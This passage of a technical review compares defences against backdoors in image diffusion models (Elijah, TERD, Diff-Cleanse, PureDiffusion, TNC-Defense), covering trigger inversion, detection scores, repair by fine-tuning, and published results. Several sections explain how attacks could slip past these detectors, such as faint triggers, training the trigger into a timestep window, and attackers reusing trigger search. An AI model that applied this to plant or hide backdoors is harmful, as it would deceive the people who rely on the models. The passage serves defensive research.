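Elijah's setting of 0.5 fits BadDiffusion exactly, because that attack's formula, c_T = s_T / (1 + √α_T), gives 0.50 on the usual schedule. *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead calls 0.5 a compromise between TrojDiff, which has no correction term, and BadDiffusion, for which it gives a value of 1. The attack that needs a value of 1 is VillanDiffusion's version for ODE samplers.

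Another reason that version is hard to detect at step T is that the backdoored network and a clean one should give similar outputs, according to a calculation that is not in these papers. The triggered tensor at this step is almost exactly ε + r, and the backdoored network should output about ε + r too. A clean network would give much the same output, because nearly everything in a normal tensor at step T is noise. The difference is clearer halfway through generation, when the backdoored network's output should contain 0.96 r, while treating the whole trigger in the tensor as noise would give 0.75 r.

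After the search produces a pattern, Elijah adds it to 16 noise tensors and generates an image from each. It then computes two scores: the average distance between pairs of images, which is small if they all show the same target, and the total variation, which is high for noisy images. A random forest trained on clean models and on models backdoored by a different attack uses these scores to classify the model. A defender who has only clean models can use thresholds instead.

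An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. The random forest classified about 98% of models correctly for TrojDiff and 100% for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion. With thresholds that misclassify 5% of clean models, the detection rate was 92% to 100%, depending on the attack and the score.

To repair a model, Elijah fine-tunes it with three terms:

‖ε_θ(ε + τ, T) − ε_f(ε, T)‖ + ‖ε_θ(ε, T) − ε_f(ε, T)‖ + ordinary training loss

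Here ε_f is a frozen copy of the backdoored network. The first term trains the model to respond to triggered noise as the copy responds to ordinary noise, and the second keeps its response to ordinary noise unchanged. These two terms disabled the real trigger within 20 updates, but a new search then found another pattern that still produced the target. An and colleagues therefore added the ordinary training loss, which worked equally well with 10% of the clean training data or the same number of images generated by the model itself. Fine-tuning on the clean data alone left the attack's success rate near 100%.

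An and colleagues count a triggered image as a successful attack if its MSE is below a threshold. By this standard, the repair eliminated the attack for every type of model except NCSN, where the success rate fell by 96%. They do not report the MSE itself after repair. The FID rose by 3% on average, but the change ranged from a 31% drop for latent diffusion models to a 25% rise with two of the ODE samplers. The scores for the 11 ODE samplers fall into the same three groups as in the VillanDiffusion paper.

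### TERD: cancelling the unknown correction

Mo and colleagues avoid having to guess λ. Suppose the network outputs ε + c r on triggered inputs, where c is unknown. If x₁ and x₂ contain the same trigger but different noise, then

(ε_θ(x₁, t) − ε₁) − (ε_θ(x₂, t) − ε₂) = c r − c r = 0

TERD searches for a trigger r that minimises the left-hand side. Its loss also includes a small term that favours larger triggers, so that the search does not settle on zero. The same loss applies to BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion.

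Constructing x₁ and x₂ requires the target image, which the defender does not have. TERD therefore first searches for the trigger at the noisiest 1% of steps, where the target hardly matters and random noise can replace it. It then runs ten DDIM steps from the recovered trigger to estimate the target, and uses this estimate to refine the trigger. The refinement includes a second loss at the least noisy 1% of steps. As published, the formula for this loss leaves out the noise and the two network outputs cancel, so the loss only rewards larger triggers. The code presumably adds noise.

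To decide whether a model has a backdoor, TERD examines the trigger instead of the images. It computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between triggered and ordinary noise for each entry of the tensor:

d = ½ (r² + γ² − 1 − ln γ²)

For BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, γ is 1 and d is r²/2. A trigger that covers the whole image gives d a high average, and a patch gives it a high variance. If either value is more than three standard deviations above the mean for clean models, TERD classifies the model as backdoored. A defender who has some backdoored models as examples can instead train a small network to classify the model.

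TERD also uses the recovered trigger to test incoming noise, rejecting a tensor if it is more probable under the triggered distribution than under N(0, I). When γ is 1, it rejects noise that is closer to the recovered trigger than to zero. This usually works if the recovery error is clearly smaller than the trigger.

This tolerance matters because the recovered triggers can be rough. For BadDiffusion, the average distance between the recovered and the real trigger was 20.7 for TERD and 32.9 for Elijah. If the real trigger is a 14 × 14 patch with values between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere, a guess of all zeros would be at most 24.2 away from it. TERD's result would then be only somewhat better than that guess, and Elijah's would be worse.

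On CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues tested 100 clean models and 120 backdoored ones, 20 for each of six attack settings. TERD correctly classified every model and all 50,000 noise tensors from each distribution. It also had perfect scores on CelebA and CelebA-HQ. The search took 11 to 25 minutes on an A100 graphics card. TERD has no repair step, so it has no post-repair MSE or FID to compare.

### Diff-Cleanse: searching for images that look alike

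Diff-Cleanse uses the generated images instead of the noise estimates to search for the trigger. It adds a candidate pattern to a batch of noise tensors, generates images, converts them to feature vectors with a pretrained network, and adjusts the pattern to make the vectors more similar.

Clean models also have patterns that make their images alike, but these images tend to be blank or noisy. Diff-Cleanse therefore penalises images whose entropy is extremely high or low. Without this penalty, its accuracy fell to between 51% and 75%, depending on the attack. The method classifies a model as backdoored if the largest group of similar images makes up at least half the batch, so it needs no other models for comparison.

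Jiang and colleagues tested 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. The accuracy was 97% for VillanDiffusion's ODE version on CIFAR-10 and 100% in every other case. But they chose some settings to suit the attack, which a real defender could not do. They used DDPM sampling for BadDiffusion models, DDIM for the others, and a looser similarity threshold for class targets. Since BadDiffusion's backdoor largely fails under DDIM, a defender would have to run the search with both samplers.

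To repair the model, Diff-Cleanse uses gradients to estimate how much each channel contributes to the loss on clean and on triggered inputs. It removes the 1% to 2% of channels where the two contributions differ most, then fine-tunes the model for 40 epochs on images the model generated. During fine-tuning, an extra loss keeps its outputs close to those of the unpruned network. The repair also worked with recovered triggers that activated the backdoor poorly.

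The attack's success rate fell by 93% to 100% for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, and by 78% to 100% for TrojDiff. The FID rose by 2.8 to 4.1, apparently in points rather than percent. For a backdoored CIFAR-10 model with an initial FID of about 8, a rise of 3.5 points would be an increase of more than 40%. Elijah's repair left the FID of such models almost unchanged in An and colleagues' tests, but no experiment compares the two repairs on the same models.

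### Elijah in other groups' tests

Mo and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues each re-tested Elijah's detector on their own models. The table compares their results with the original ones. The VillanDiffusion models in the TERD test used EDM, a different diffusion model.

| Attack | Accuracy, An and colleagues | Accuracy, Jiang and colleagues | Clean models recognised, Mo and colleagues | Backdoored models caught, Mo and colleagues |
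|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% (single-image target) | 0% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 62% | 3% | 62% |
| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion | 100% | 50% | – | – |

In Mo and colleagues' TrojDiff test, Elijah classified every model as backdoored, even the clean ones. The training data may partly explain this. Mo and colleagues trained TERD's detector on five clean models and 50 backdoored ones that shared a trigger and target. If they trained Elijah's detector on the same set, it had far fewer clean examples than the roughly 120 used in the original Elijah study. Both groups were also promoting their own defences.

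Jiang and colleagues also measured how often the recovered triggers produced the target. For VillanDiffusion's ODE version on CIFAR-10, Elijah's triggers produced it 9% of the time and Diff-Cleanse's 83%. This fits the calculation above, in which step T reveals little about that backdoor. On CelebA-HQ, Elijah recognised all the ODE models correctly even though its triggers never produced the target. It must have detected some side effect of the attack, and a defender would have no target image to show as proof.

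Jiang and colleagues discuss TERD but did not run it, so these studies do not show which of the two newer methods is better.

### PureDiffusion: more timesteps, and a use for attackers

If step T contains too little information, a search can include other steps. PureDiffusion (Truong and Le, 2024) does this by looking for a trigger whose shift persists across several timesteps. An and colleagues had avoided later steps because the tensors there also depend on the unknown target.

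Truong and Le extended the method in their 2025 dual-purpose framework and also used it for attacks. An attacker who has already trained a backdoor can run the same optimisation to find a trigger that activates it more reliably.

### TNC-Defense: detecting a trigger while the model runs

TNC-Defense, by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, does not search for a trigger. It is intended for text-to-image services whose owners will not show their weights to an auditor but agree to share logs of the network's noise estimates. From these logs, the auditor calculates how much the estimate changes between adjacent timesteps:

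TNC_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_{t−1})

Temporal noise consistency (TNC) compares the model's noise estimates at adjacent steps. These are normally similar, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments they changed abruptly at certain steps when the prompt contained a trigger. The auditor first measures the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of TNC_t on 500 clean samples, then flags a prompt if its TNC_t exceeds μ_t + k_t σ_t at any step in roughly the first 60% of generation. The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5 at steps where clean runs vary most to 6 where they vary least, which reduces false alarms at the steadier steps.

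Detection requires someone to submit a prompt containing the trigger while the service is keeping logs. An auditor who tests a backdoored model only with clean prompts will find nothing. The repair requires at least one triggered prompt, access to the weights, and a reference model that responds normally to that prompt.

The service owner first has a language model add harmless details to the flagged prompt, which gives 100 variants that should still contain the trigger. The suspect model and the reference model each generate an image for every variant. Fine-tuning then minimises

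‖ε_θ(x_ref, t, p) − ε‖² + 0.1 · cos(ε_θ(x_ref, t, p), ε_θ(x_bad, t, p))

where p is the prompt, and x_ref and x_bad are noisy versions of the reference model's image and the suspect model's image. The first term teaches the model to denoise the normal image despite the trigger. The second pushes its estimates for the two images apart.

The training covers only the part of generation where the detector found abnormal changes, which was the first 20% for two of the attacks and the first 60% for the other two. It takes 50 updates, or about three minutes on an A100. In one experiment, the attack still succeeded 42% of the time when the 50 updates were spread over all timesteps, compared with 0% for the targeted repair. With 200 updates over all timesteps, the rate fell to 0.3%, but the FID on clean prompts was 50.6 instead of 46.6.

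| Attack | Success before repair | Success after repair | Clean FID before | Clean FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 100% | 0% | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 100% | 0% | 41.2 | 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 47% | 4% | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| Personalised backdoor | 93% | 2% | 54.8 | 35.1 |

All four attacks put the trigger in the prompt. The average FID changes little, from 42.9 to 42.4, because a large drop for the personalised backdoor offsets increases of 11% to 22% for the other three. Wang and colleagues do not report an MSE here.

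The detector averaged 86% accuracy across five attacks, compared with 75% for the next best method. UFID, which looks for suspiciously similar images, had an average AUC of 0.65 in these tests, well below the 0.90 its developers reported for models with text prompts. An attacker can weaken TNC detection by training the model to keep adjacent noise estimates similar, but this noticeably damaged the generated images.

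Wang and colleagues did not test triggers in the starting noise, and there are reasons to doubt that their method would detect them. On VillanDiffusion's path for ODE samplers, a well-trained network outputs ε + s_t r, with the same ε at every step. Only s_t changes, falling by about 0.04 during the first half of generation. Estimates at adjacent steps would therefore agree unusually well, and a test that flags only large changes would miss the backdoor. Real networks are less exact than this calculation assumes, so an experiment is needed to settle this.

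### Small triggers and class targets

Small triggers don't seem to make inversion harder, even though they affect few entries. Elijah detected TrojDiff backdoors with white squares from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 pixels, and TERD had perfect scores for trigger sizes from 4 × 4 to 14 × 14. Class targets might still make inversion harder because their images differ from one another.

Faint triggers may be harder to detect. When Mo and colleagues reduced TrojDiff's trigger to a tenth of its strength, TERD's detection rate fell. At that strength, noise with the trigger overlapped with noise without it, so the attack also damaged ordinary images, and a user might have noticed the problem anyway.

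Class targets cause problems for methods that look for similar images. Elijah's score relies on the images all showing the same target, and Jiang and colleagues consider it suitable only for single-image targets. Diff-Cleanse detected all the class attacks with its looser threshold, but its recovered triggers produced the right class only 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 100% for TrojDiff's single-image target. TERD, which examines the trigger itself, also achieved perfect scores on TrojDiff's class targets.

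### Attacks from 2026

Elijah, TERD and Diff-Cleanse predate TooBad, TEMPO-Diffusion and BadRSSD, and Wang and colleagues tested TNC-Defense only on older attacks. The only evidence on how TooBad and BadRSSD fare against detectors comes from the attacks' designers.

Even a defender who recovered TooBad's faint trigger perfectly would have difficulty detecting it. If the trigger stays within its stated limits, TERD's noise test would miss at least 3% of triggered tensors and reject about the same share of ordinary ones. If the trigger is twice as strong as those limits allow, as its success rate suggests, both error rates would drop to about 0.01%.

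TEMPO-Diffusion may avoid these searches because it trains the trigger only into a window of timesteps, such as 750 to 250. Elijah examines step T, and TERD examines the first and last 1% of steps, where the model was never trained on the trigger. An and colleagues report that a similar evasion, which left step T clean and started the backdoor one step later, failed because the trigger's shift did not survive the clean step. But in TEMPO-Diffusion's CIFAR-10 tests with DDIM, triggered noise nearly always activated the backdoor, even after 250 timesteps without trigger training.
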